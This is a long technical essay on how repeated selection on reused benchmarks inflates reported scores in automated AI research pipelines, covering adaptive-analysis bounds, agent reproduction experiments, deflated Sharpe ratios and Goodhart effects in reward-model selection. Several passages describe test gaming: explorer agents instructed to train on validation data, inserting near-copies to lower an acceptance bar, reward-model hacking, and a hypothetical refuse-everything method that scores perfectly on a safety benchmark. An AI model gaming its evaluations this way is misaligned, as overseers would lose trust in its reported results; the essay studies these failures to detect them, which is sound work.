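With 768 random submissions and 400 hidden answers, the majority vote would score about 78% and picking the best submission would score about 58%, though true accuracy is 50% in both cases. In general, the majority vote's error grows with √(*k*/*n*) for *k* submissions and *n* hidden answers, compared with √(ln *k*/*n*) for picking the best. Both searches try the same number of candidates, so counting candidates would not reveal this difference.

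Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Their proof bounds the error by counting the possible transcripts of released scores. Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of *η* there can be only about 1/*η* improvements, and the whole transcript can be reconstructed from a record of when they happened and what the scores were. The length of that record grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, *k*. With *n* test examples, the error is at most of order (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). The guarantee applies to the best score so far and not to every submission. When Blum and Hardt recomputed a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, so the protection had little downside.

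The Ladder has weaknesses that matter for research pipelines. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a flaw that leads to severe overfitting when the test sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A pipeline that gives each of its parallel agents a separate running best is much like a participant with many accounts.

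Decisions also leak information if there are enough of them. Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes unrelated to the label. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes correlated with the label, used the holdout to check each correlation, and built a classifier from 500 attributes that passed. The classifier scored over 63% on the same holdout, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

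Their remedy, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's result on the training data with its result on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst gets only the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ, the analyst gets the holdout result with noise added, and Thresholdout deducts one unit from a fixed budget. The number of queries it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, if few of the analyst's ideas overfit. In the experiment on random labels, Thresholdout kept the classifier from fitting the holdout.

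### Why reused benchmarks have held up

By these bounds, machine learning benchmarks should have become unreliable long ago, because researchers have selected models on the same public test sets for years, with every score visible. Private test sets also leak information through reported scores. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

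Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, tested whether years of selecting models on one popular set of labelled images had inflated their scores. They built a new test set as similar to the old one as they could, and accuracy dropped by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. But the drop was smaller for newer models. If selection on the old images had caused it, the newest models should have dropped most, since they had the most opportunity to adapt to those images. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly different, and that even small differences reduce the models' accuracy.

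The same four researchers extended the work to ImageNet, a larger image collection, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). The new tests ranked the models in almost exactly the same order as the old ones, and each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Roelofs and colleagues then compared public and final results in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), which argues for using competitions to evaluate AI, calls these results deeply surprising.

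There are exceptions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots the competitions with the largest gaps between public and private scores and warns that participants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. Because the plot includes only the largest gaps, it shows that overfitting happens but not how often.

Blum and Hardt offer an explanation for the good record. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is following the Ladder without knowing it. The scores contain thousands of bits, but the researcher acts on very few of them. (Resemblance between competing models, the subject of a later section, probably helps too.)

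The allowed error also depends on the size of the test set. The 283-bit transcript allows an error of 50 points on 400 items but only 4.5 points on 50,000, the size of ImageNet's standard evaluation set. The record of large image benchmarks is therefore weak reassurance for a pipeline that reuses a few hundred items, or for loops like Hu and Tang's that reuse as few as 16.

### Testing the view on research agents

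If searches use little of the information they receive, we should be able to remove most of it without hurting the results. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this with AI research agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Agents suit the experiment because, unlike human researchers, they can start again with no memory of what they saw.

In this set-up, an explorer agent repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set, for up to several hundred rounds. Each time the explorer set a new record, a second agent compressed the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A third agent, the reproducer, received only this prompt and the training data, not the validation data or the explorer's code. All three agents were instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

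The eight datasets covered census records, synthetic gene data, film reviews, two image-classification tasks, image generation, language modelling and human preferences between chatbot answers. The reproducer matched the explorer at 38 of 41 record-setting points with 32-token prompts, and at the same number with 64-token prompts. A match meant a validation result no more than 5% worse in relative terms. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10.

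One language-modelling strategy had about 30 non-default choices and still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, although performance fell sharply at 8. On the six datasets tested with an empty prompt, the reproducer did about as well as the explorer's first attempt but never reached the explorer's later results. The short prompts therefore contained something the explorer had found.

The second experiment limited what the explorer itself received to one bit per attempt, which told it whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On held-back data from all eight datasets, these explorers matched or slightly exceeded the ones that saw full scores.

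One-bit feedback also makes the description-length bound useful. Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 attempts and 7 improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, and the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49, so there are about 14 million possible transcripts, and 24 bits are enough to identify one. With 5,000 validation examples, the bound is 4.7 points. A sharper inequality for right-or-wrong scores reduced it to between 0.6 and 2.5 points across the five classification datasets. The actual differences between validation and held-back accuracy were at most 1.9 points and stayed within the bounds. On a 400-item benchmark, the basic formula would give a bound of 17 points for the same transcript. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also releases only decisions, and divides the permitted chance of error among all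 possible decision histories.

In the third experiment, Bertran and colleagues tried to make the theory fail. They told explorers to maximize the validation result by any means and gave them the validation examples. On several tasks they also rewarded memorization by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. The explorers trained on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 record-setting points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-back one. If those gains came from memorized examples, a short prompt should not be able to pass them on, and reproducers with 128-token prompts did fall short of the explorer at all 38 points. They also fell short at 6 of the 64 points without such a gap, so the test correctly cleared 91% of those.

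These results are good evidence that ordinary agent searches end in strategies that are easy to describe. They are weaker evidence that short prompts can detect overfitting in general, because the cheating was blatant. An agent that trains on validation examples relies on data the reproducer does not have, but subtler tuning to a benchmark's quirks might fit into a sentence.

The guarantee for the prompts is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32 tokens can contain over 500 bits, and the bound for 5,000 examples is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, since real prompts use a small, predictable part of the vocabulary. They treat the token count as a rough indicator of how much information got through. Strictly, the bound covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

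### Information outside the transcript

A transcript is a fair account only if it includes all the information about the test data that the search uses. A language model's training data may have included the test items, or papers about what works on them. A prompt of a few words can then draw on that information without the count including it. This is a particular concern for old public datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

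Bertran and colleagues argue that the leak was small in their experiments, because the explorers improved gradually and the reproducers did worse with very short prompts. On ImageNet they also banned pretrained image models. But they accept that this evidence is inconclusive, and that datasets collected after the model's training ended would be a better test. Gradual improvement shows that the model didn't start with the best strategy, but its choices of what to try next may still have depended on the test data.

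A more basic limit is that the bounds compare a method's score on the benchmark's items with its expected score on new items of the same kind. They do not compare either score with true quality. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) makes the same point about a related set of guarantees, which hold only relative to a chosen reference evaluator that may be systematically wrong.

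Suppose the invented pipeline's benchmark contains only harmful requests, and a model passes an item by refusing. A training method that makes the model refuse everything would score 100% on both the benchmark and a fresh set of harmful requests, so its error, as the bounds define it, would be zero. The method fits in a two-word prompt, so a reproducer would match it easily, and one bit of feedback would be enough to select it.

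## View three: estimate the winner's luck from the number of trials

The bounds in view two hold in the worst case, so they often allow errors much larger than ordinary searches produce. A third view, from empirical finance, replaces the bound with an estimate. Finance researchers have the same problem as a research pipeline, because they often test many trading strategies on the same price history and report the best one. Their remedy is to record every trial, estimate the best score that luck alone would produce in that many trials, and accept the winner only if it scores higher than that estimate.

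### The best of many useless strategies

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed in the past. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of returns per year gives an annual figure. A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the annual figure estimated from one year of data has a standard error of about 1.

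In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated how good the best of several useless strategies will look. With one year of data and ten strategies, the best has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57. With five years of data, the expected best reaches 1 at 45 strategies. They warn that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find a useless strategy that scores 1. That is too strong, because the chance at 45 is about 44%.

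The general formula for this threshold is:

SR₀ = √*V* · *K*(*N*), where *K*(*N*) = (1 − *γ*)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ*Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))

*N* is the number of trials and *V* is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*, *γ* is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577), and *e* is about 2.718. *K*(*N*) approximates the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws, so it is how many standard deviations the luckiest candidate should be above the average. For 100 draws it gives 2.53, compared with an exact value of 2.51. The formula has no term for the average score because useless strategies average zero. A version for benchmarks has to add the average candidate's score.

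Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, built a test on this threshold that also corrects for returns that are not normally distributed:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀)√(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *s*·SR + (*k* − 1)SR²/4) )

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, *T* is the number of returns, and *s* and *k* are the skewness and kurtosis of those returns (*k* is 3 for a normal distribution). The denominator makes the test stricter for strategies with occasional large losses. Researchers usually require a DSR of at least 0.95.

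Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied the test to a search in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 composed 100 strategies for large US stocks. The best had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over the five years used for the search. The record contained 102 trials, which put the threshold at 1.21. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio over five years is about 0.45, so the winner was 0.48/0.45 = 1.07 standard errors above the threshold, giving a DSR of 0.86. If it had been the only strategy tried, it would have been nearly 3.8 standard errors above zero and would have passed easily. Over the next four years, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18 and it returned 4.7%, compared with 40.8% for holding the stocks.

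A DSR of 0.86 does not mean that the strategy has an 86% chance of working, because that probability also depends on how many of the strategies people try are any good. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list this kind of confusion among the field's common mistakes in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*.

### The luck ceiling of the invented pipeline

The same reasoning applies to benchmark scores. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) uses it for machine learning competitions, where the highest scorer among many entrants is not necessarily the best.

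In the invented pipeline, the 400 benchmark items give each score a standard error of 2 points. Suppose randomness in training contributes another 1.5, for a combined standard error of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points. If the 768 benchmark runs were independent candidates of equal true quality, the luckiest should score 2.5 × 3.18 = 7.9 points too high. With a true pass rate of 80%, the pipeline would report about 88%. (This assumes that it reports the highest of all 768 scores. It may not, since a variant can replace a parent that scored higher.)

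| Trials counted | *K*(*N*) | Luck ceiling, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (finalists only) | 1.46 | 3.6 |
| 128 (ranking stage) | 2.62 | 6.5 |
| 768 (every benchmark run) | 3.18 | 7.9 |
| 7,680 (ten times as many) | 3.80 | 9.5 |

The judge's filter adds nothing to the ceiling because it produces no benchmark scores. The 640 refinement runs add only 1.4 points, although view one attributed 30 of its 40 bits to refinement. *K*(*N*) treats every variant as another draw from a single pool, which ignores that each round starts from an earlier winner.

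The luck ceiling is an average, so the luckiest of 768 equal candidates exceeds it in about 43% of searches. To accept a winner that was only lucky just 5% of the time, the pipeline would need to require a lead of about 9.5 points. Requiring a DSR of 0.95 is stricter, because it adds 1.64 standard errors of a single score to the expected maximum, for a total of 12.1 points. Luck alone would produce a lead that large in fewer than one search in 1,000.

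Some automated research systems already check for luck, but their threshold doesn't rise with the number of trials. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a system that accepts a new program without a rerun if it beats the current best by more than two standard deviations of the run-to-run noise, and reruns it with a second random seed if the improvement is smaller. In a search of about 27 equally good candidates, the luckiest will on average score two standard deviations above the mean. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) measures the seed noise before it credits any improvement and reruns its reported best on new seeds. Rerunning removes luck in the seeds but, as with BRED, not luck in the test data.

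### Moving the threshold inside the search

Researchers normally apply the correction after the search ends, but in a second study, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), Gençay made it part of the search. A language model writes a strategy, the system backtests and records it, and the model uses the feedback to write another. After each trial, the system recalculates √*V*·*K*(*N*) from the trials recorded so far. A new strategy replaces the current best only if it scores higher and clears this threshold, which Gençay calls the bar. The system checks the winner again at the end and reports "no certifiable discovery" if the winner fails.

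Gençay fixed the main protocol in advance and ran 53 searches with GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, most of them with about 100 candidates. The searches covered 453 US stocks and 39 exchange-traded funds, plus a later, exploratory set that also used data from company accounts. The system reported a strategy in all 16 searches without a bar and in one of the 37 with a bar.

He then tested one strategy from each search on years of data that the search had not used. If a search produced no certified strategy, he tested the last one that had provisionally cleared the bar, or the starting plan if none had. In all 53 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio included zero. The median Sharpe ratio for GPT-4.1 on US stocks without a bar was −0.22. The one certified strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

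These results are consistent with a bar that correctly rejects luck, but also with one that rejects almost everything. Gençay acknowledges that he planted no strategy with a known advantage, so the study can't measure how often the bar would reject a good one. The intervals extend about 0.9 on either side, which rules out only large advantages. In the exploratory set, the searches without a bar chose strategies that later scored as high as 0.77, while the searches with a bar certified nothing. Gençay takes the single certification as a sign that the bar discriminates, but one strategy is weak evidence, especially when the later data did not confirm its advantage. More data would help, but he calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new returns to stand two standard errors above zero.

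The bar can also be used to decide when to stop a search. Gençay tried a rule that ends the search once the bar has been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. All three GPT-4.1 searches with this rule ended after 8 or 9 trials, about a twelfth of the usual 103, and cost about $0.10 each instead of $1.80. Their strategies did about as well on later data as those from full searches. A second rule, which gave the search a budget that grew with each success, never stopped one early. Stopping early did little harm here partly because there was apparently nothing to find. When Gençay applied the three-trial rule to 12 recorded searches, it ended all of them before the 30th trial, so it would also have missed a good idea that first appeared on the 40th.

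### How mediocre candidates lower the bar

When the bar depends on the search's own record, adding candidates can change it. Gençay found that adding mediocre candidates lowers the bar, an effect he calls variance dilution.

Suppose the record holds *N* trials and the next candidate scores exactly the average. The squared deviations from the average still have the same sum, but the variance now spreads that sum over one more trial, so √*V* falls by a fraction of about 1/(2*N*). The extra trial also raises *K*(*N*), but only by a fraction of about 1/(2*N* ln *N*). With 100 trials in the record, √*V* falls by about 0.5% and *K*(*N*) rises by about 0.1%. The relative change in the bar is roughly:

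−(1/(2*N*)) · (1 − 1/ln *N*)

This is negative whenever *N* is 3 or more.

Adding many candidates with average scores lowers the bar substantially. If the Sharpe ratios of 30 trials have a standard deviation of 0.5, the bar is 0.5 × 2.07 = 1.04. Another 30 candidates with exactly average scores reduce the standard deviation to 0.35 and raise *K*(*N*) to 2.35, which puts the bar at 0.82. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.9 failed before and now passes, although there is no new evidence in its favour.

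Gençay tested this by inserting 30 near-copies, all close to average, into 12 recorded searches, starting at trial 30. The bar fell by a median of 0.18. He then tried two defences. The first sets a minimum for *V*, chosen beforehand from earlier searches, and it reduced the median fall to 0.05. The second never lets the bar drop below its previous highest value, which removed the fall altogether. After the near-copies went in, four of the 12 searches accepted a new strategy under the undefended bar, compared with one under each defence. However, under the second defence an unusual candidate can raise the bar permanently, so there is some reason to avoid such candidates once a search has found a promising strategy.

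There is little evidence so far that a model will exploit the effect. Gençay counted a strategy as a near-copy if its returns had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of an earlier one. Near-copies made up 69% of GPT-4.1's candidates when it could see the bar, 65% when it could not, and 64% when it saw a bar that could not fall. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but each condition had only three searches, and the difference nearly vanished at correlation cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.99.

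### A hundred trials or seven

A hundred strategies that trade almost alike amount to fewer than a hundred independent trials. Gençay reports in the abstract that a hundred trials amounted to "6 to 8 effectively independent return streams". This figure is an effective rank, calculated from eigenvalues, and is roughly the number of separate directions in which the candidates' returns vary. His results table instead lists the Kish effective size, which depends on the average correlation between pairs of candidates and ranges from 10 to 32 for full-length searches. A third measure, the number of distinct hypotheses, ranges from 22 to 44.

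Using an effective count would have lowered the bar by between 0.19 and 0.36, but Gençay kept the full count during the search and calculated the effective counts only afterwards. Adding many near-copies raises the average correlation, which lowers the effective count and therefore *K*(*N*). It also lowers *V*, so with an effective count both factors would fall and dilution would be easier. With the full count, *K*(*N*) at least rises with every copy. This is a good reason to use the full count when the search can influence the bar, but not in a report written after the search, where the full count overstates the luck.

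### Real differences counted as noise

*V* is harder to get right than *N*. In Gençay's bar, it is the variance of all the recorded scores, which includes real differences between candidates as well as luck. In the two-variable model from the first section, where quality and error each have a variance of 1, the winner of 100 candidates has an expected score of 3.55, half of which comes from quality. But the scores have a variance of 2, so the luck ceiling is √2 × 2.51, which is also 3.55. The winner exceeds it about 45% of the time, as often as if every difference were noise. When quality and error are both normal, a bar based on the spread of scores can't be used to tell whether the differences in a search are real or luck, only to identify a winner that scores far above the other candidates.

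One alternative is to use the known measurement error, as the 2.5-point calculation did. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of trading models, does this because most of its 545 recorded trials were not measured in Sharpe ratios. This also prevents variance dilution, since mediocre candidates don't change the measurement error of a score. With only 139 days of test data, the study's threshold was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4 annualized, and no strategy came near it.

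Using measurement error alone still overestimates the winner's luck when candidates really differ, because a better candidate needs less luck to win. In the two-variable model, this method gives 2.51, while the winner's actual error averages 1.77. Hu and Tang get closer by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the measured scores to estimate how much candidates really differ. Suppose scores in the invented pipeline have a standard deviation of 4 points and a measurement error of 2.5. Error then makes up 6.25/16, or 39%, of the variance. If the winner scored 12.7 points above average (4 × 3.18), about 5 of those points would be due to luck. Using measurement error alone would give 7.9 points, and using the full spread would give 12.7, the winner's entire lead.

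In Hu and Tang's loops, this adjustment worked well on average. With 16 test items, it reduced the gap between the winners' mean advantage and the mean on held-out items from 5.0 points to no more than 0.6, though estimates from single runs were imprecise. But over whole runs, none of the acceptance rules Hu and Tang tested, including one based on this kind of estimate, beat keeping whatever scored best.

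Their scores were not normally distributed, because a few disastrous rewrites created a long lower tail. When Hu and Tang predicted what share of a winner's lead would survive on new items, the normal model was off by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.034 for a model that used the actual distribution.

Failed runs inflate *V* even though they never win. For 100 candidates with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the luck ceiling is 6.3 points. If one of them is a broken run that scores 60 points below the others, the ceiling rises to 16.4. A pipeline that estimates *V* from its own record should therefore leave out failed runs or use a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect. In trading, returns also have calm and turbulent periods, and *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives the uncertainty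 of the Sharpe ratio for that case.

### Trials missing from the record

Bailey and colleagues complain that analysts rarely report how many variants they tried, so investors cannot judge the result. An automated system can keep a complete record if every candidate has to pass through the same evaluation code. Gençay's model could only combine approved building blocks, and the system logged each strategy when scoring it. A coding agent with its own access to the benchmark could run trials without logging them.

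Researchers also disagree about what to count. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) reports eight results but corrects for 14,580 trials, which is the number of possible combinations of settings and random seeds, whether or not anyone ran them. Correcting for 14,580 trials instead of eight makes the threshold nearly three times as high, and none of the paper's performance margins passes it. But a combination that nobody ran could not have produced a lucky result, so 14,580 is too many for estimating the winner's luck.

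Because *K*(*N*) grows slowly, moderate mistakes in a large count have little effect on the ceiling. If the invented pipeline had run ten times as many trials as it recorded, the ceiling would be 9.5 points instead of 7.9. Counting only the eight finalists is much worse, because it cuts the ceiling to 3.6 points.

### Estimating luck without a count

Zhang and colleagues do not use the trial count. Their method, SIREN, starts with the shortlist from a finished search. It randomly splits test items that the search never used into two halves. Scores on one half determine how much weight each shortlisted candidate gets, and scores on the other half measure the result. SIREN averages the results over ten splits and gets a margin of error by randomly reweighting the test items.

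They tested it on mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with 11 language models and two prompt-search methods. On average, the winner's own score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. Much of this gap may be a real difference in accuracy rather than luck. The reference value is based on SIREN's weights, which give a candidate with 10 points more accuracy only about 11% more weight. The reference value is therefore close to the shortlist's average, which the best candidate should beat even on new items.

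Another method in the same comparison estimates the luck better. It picks the top scorer on one half of the items and measures it on the other half, again over repeated splits. The winner's own score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the score from this method. That gap probably still overstates the luck a little, because half the items identify the best candidate less reliably than the full set does.

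SIREN can ignore the earlier trials only because its test items are new to the search. If the invented pipeline split the 400 items it had already used, the finalists' scores would be inflated on both halves, because the earlier stages selected them using all 400.

### Errors that are not luck

A correction for luck can't detect a score that is wrong for some other reason. In his first study, Gençay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a DSR of 1.00. On the held-out years its Sharpe ratio was even higher, at 51.5, because it used the next day's returns there too. A larger trial count would have made no difference, since luck practically never produces a score that high.

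## View four: the scorer's errors matter more than the amount of selection

Wahi points out that a uniformly generous scorer still ranks candidates correctly, and this holds at any selection pressure. If the benchmark in the invented pipeline gave every method 10 points too many, the reported score would be 10 points too high whether the pipeline chose among 8 candidates or 8 million. Any other distortion that keeps the candidates in order is equally harmless to the choice, even under 40 bits of selection, because best-of-*n* uses only the ranking.

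On the fourth view, the total bits of selection are a poor guide to harm unless we also know which candidates the scorer overrates and how often the generator writes them.

### The same selection with different scorers

Wahi's argument, discussed in view one, that distance from the generator cannot rank procedures by risk rests on a small counterexample. A generator writes three outputs equally often. All three are worth 0, but the scorer gives the second one a 1. One procedure changes the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a KL divergence of 0.280 nats from the generator. Another changes them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a divergence of 0.013 nats. The first procedure's divergence is about 20 times as large, but it makes the overrated output less likely, so the average overstatement falls from 0.33 to 0.15. The second procedure raises it to 0.40.

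A pipeline that selects on this score would never make the first move, because that move lowers the score. Wahi's other example, which has five possible outputs and two scorers, is closer to a real pipeline because it uses ordinary best-of-*n*.

| Output | Share of raw output | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
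| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

An unselected output has an average true quality of 0.31. Best-of-8 raises this to 0.68 with scorer A and lowers it to 0.003 with scorer B, which gives its highest score to a worthless output that the generator produces half the time. Both searches apply 3 bits of selection, and the output distribution with scorer B is closer to the generator's (0.67 nats, compared with 1.11 for scorer A). Scorer A also fails when there are enough draws. Its worst error is on output e, which the generator produces once in 200 attempts, and with 4,096 draws the selected output is almost always e, whose true quality is 0.10.

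Real models show similar differences. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had one language model write 512 answers to each question and one reward model pick the best, which is 9 bits of selection. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% with fewer answers and fell to 71.5% with 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

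They then changed the scorer but kept the number of answers the same. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The new scorer deducted points when that prediction was poor, which suggested that the answer was unusual. Accuracy with 512 answers rose to 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard.

### Light and heavy tails

A scorer can work well for 10 candidates and fail for 10,000 if very large errors are rare but still likely to turn up among 10,000. An error distribution has a light tail if the chance of an error above *x* falls at least exponentially fast as *x* grows, as with normal errors. It has a heavy tail if that chance falls more slowly than any exponential, as with a power law such as 1/*x*³.

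Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what this difference does to selection. Let a candidate's score be its true quality *V* plus an error *X*, and keep only candidates that score at least *t*. They assume that:

- *X* and *V* are independent, and *V* has a finite mean
- *X* has a heavy tail of a slightly stricter kind, such that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of the two almost always accounts for it
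- very high values of *V* are much rarer than equally large errors (for some *p* > 1, *t*ᵖ·P(*V* > *t*)/P(*X* > *t*) goes to zero)

Then, as the bar *t* rises,

E[*V* | *V* + *X* ≥ *t*] → E[*V*]

A candidate of quality *v* clears the bar *t* if its error *X* exceeds *t* − *v*. Average quality is zero, so selection favours a good candidate over an average one only to the extent that P(*X* > *t* − *v*) is larger than P(*X* > *t*). The table gives the ratio of these probabilities for a candidate with *v* = 2.

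| Bar | Power-law error, P(*X* > *x*) = 1/*x*³ | Normal error, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 4,700 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 82 million |
| 100 | 1.06 | about 10⁸⁶ |

With normal errors, a candidate that clears a high bar is almost certainly very good. If true quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected candidates grows without limit as the bar rises. With power-law errors, nearly every candidate that clears a bar of 100 has one enormous error, and a good candidate is barely more likely to clear it than a mediocre one.

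Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed result "catastrophic Goodhart", where "catastrophic" means only that true quality returns to its unselected average. Under their assumptions it can't fall below that average, because when errors are independent, a better candidate is at least as likely as a worse one to pass the selection threshold. In the invented pipeline, the equivalent would be to run 768 benchmarks and report a method that has an excellent score but is no safer than a random proposal.

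Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied best-of-*n* when true quality has an upper limit. With normally distributed errors, the winner's quality climbs towards that limit as *n* grows. If the error tail is exactly exponential, the winner's quality levels off below the limit. With heavy tails, it rises at first and then falls back to the average. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, the four heaviest-tailed error distributions produced this fall at every level of correlation tested. A much milder heavy tail did not, though in theory it would in a longer search.

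Kwa and colleagues also proved a result about KL divergence that is awkward for view one. If raw scores have a heavy tail, there is always some distribution of outputs with an average score as high as anyone likes and a KL divergence from the generator as close to zero as anyone likes. To construct one, give a total probability of *c*/*t* to the outputs that score above *t*. This adds at least *c* to the average score in the limit, at a KL cost of no more than about

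(*c*/*t*) · ln(1/P(score > *t*))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the KL shrinks toward zero as *t* grows. For the power law in the table and *c* = 10, it is about 0.15 nats at *t* = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at *t* = 1,000,000. With a light tail this can't happen, because a limit on KL also limits the average score.

Existing reward models seem to produce scores with light tails, which suggests but does not prove that their errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues examined two models, using up to 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model. One model's scores on the random strings were ambiguous, but its scores on the written answers looked roughly normal. A search for text that would fool this reward model raised the score from 0.33 to 2.24. However, the text was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time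 would be about 13 nats from its starting point, and its average score would rise by about 0.02.

A benchmark scored from 0 to 100 cannot have heavy-tailed errors in the strict sense, because its errors have a maximum size. The closest equivalent is a rare trick that earns full marks whatever the method's true quality, like the one-in-100,000 trick in view one.

### Errors that depend on quality

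Light tails are much less reassuring if the size of the error depends on how good the candidate is. Kwa and colleagues expect that it usually does, and think this is why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall even though reward models seem to have light tails.

In their counterexample, true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average get an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored perfectly. If every candidate had that error, harder selection would raise true quality without limit. Removing the error from the best and worst candidates puts a ceiling on it, because the easiest way to get an extreme score is now to be mediocre and lucky. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It should be 1, since the better candidates within the mediocre range still clear a high bar more easily, but the ceiling is real.)

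Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal but most spread out at one level of quality, a long enough search ends up selecting candidates from that level. If that level is below average, best-of-*n* eventually does worse than a random pick. In one simulated case where longer searches reduced true quality, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. A lighter error tail doesn't necessarily help, either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which large errors go with low quality and a lighter tail makes true quality fall faster.

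For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the search turns harmful. Suppose right answers have an average score of *μ*c with a standard deviation of *σ*c, wrong answers have *μ*w and *σ*w, and all scores are normal. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers are more spread out, accuracy first rises with *n* and then falls towards zero. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

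*n* = exp( (*μ*c − *μ*w)² / 2(*σ*w − *σ*c)² )

If right answers lead by 1 point on average, and scores have a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the danger point is about 7 candidates. Reducing the 1.5 to 1.25 raises it to about 3,000. The formula gives only an order of magnitude, but a modest change in the scorer can move the danger point from 3 bits of selection to more than 11.

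Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were right less often than the average answer, and all six involved code generation. The top-scoring of 32 programs was correct less often than a random one by 17 percentage points for one reward model with 7 billion parameters, and by 8 points for one with 340 billion. The other four tasks had no such failures under the same amount of selection (5 bits).

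### Judges that share an error

A common defence is to average the scores of several judges, so that a candidate can't win by fooling one of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyzed how much this helps when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. If each of *J* judges has an error variance of *σ*² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *ρ*, the error of their average has variance

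*v* = *σ*²(1/*J* + (*J* − 1)*ρ*/*J*)

More judges shrink the first term, but the second approaches *ρσ*², which is the part of the error they share. If errors have tails no thicker than a normal distribution's, the expected overstatement of the best of *K* candidates is at most

*b* + √(2*v* ln *K*)

Here *b* is the panel's average leniency on the task in question. It makes all the scores too high but doesn't affect which candidate wins. (For errors that aren't normal, *v* has to be a somewhat larger number that also reflects the tail.)

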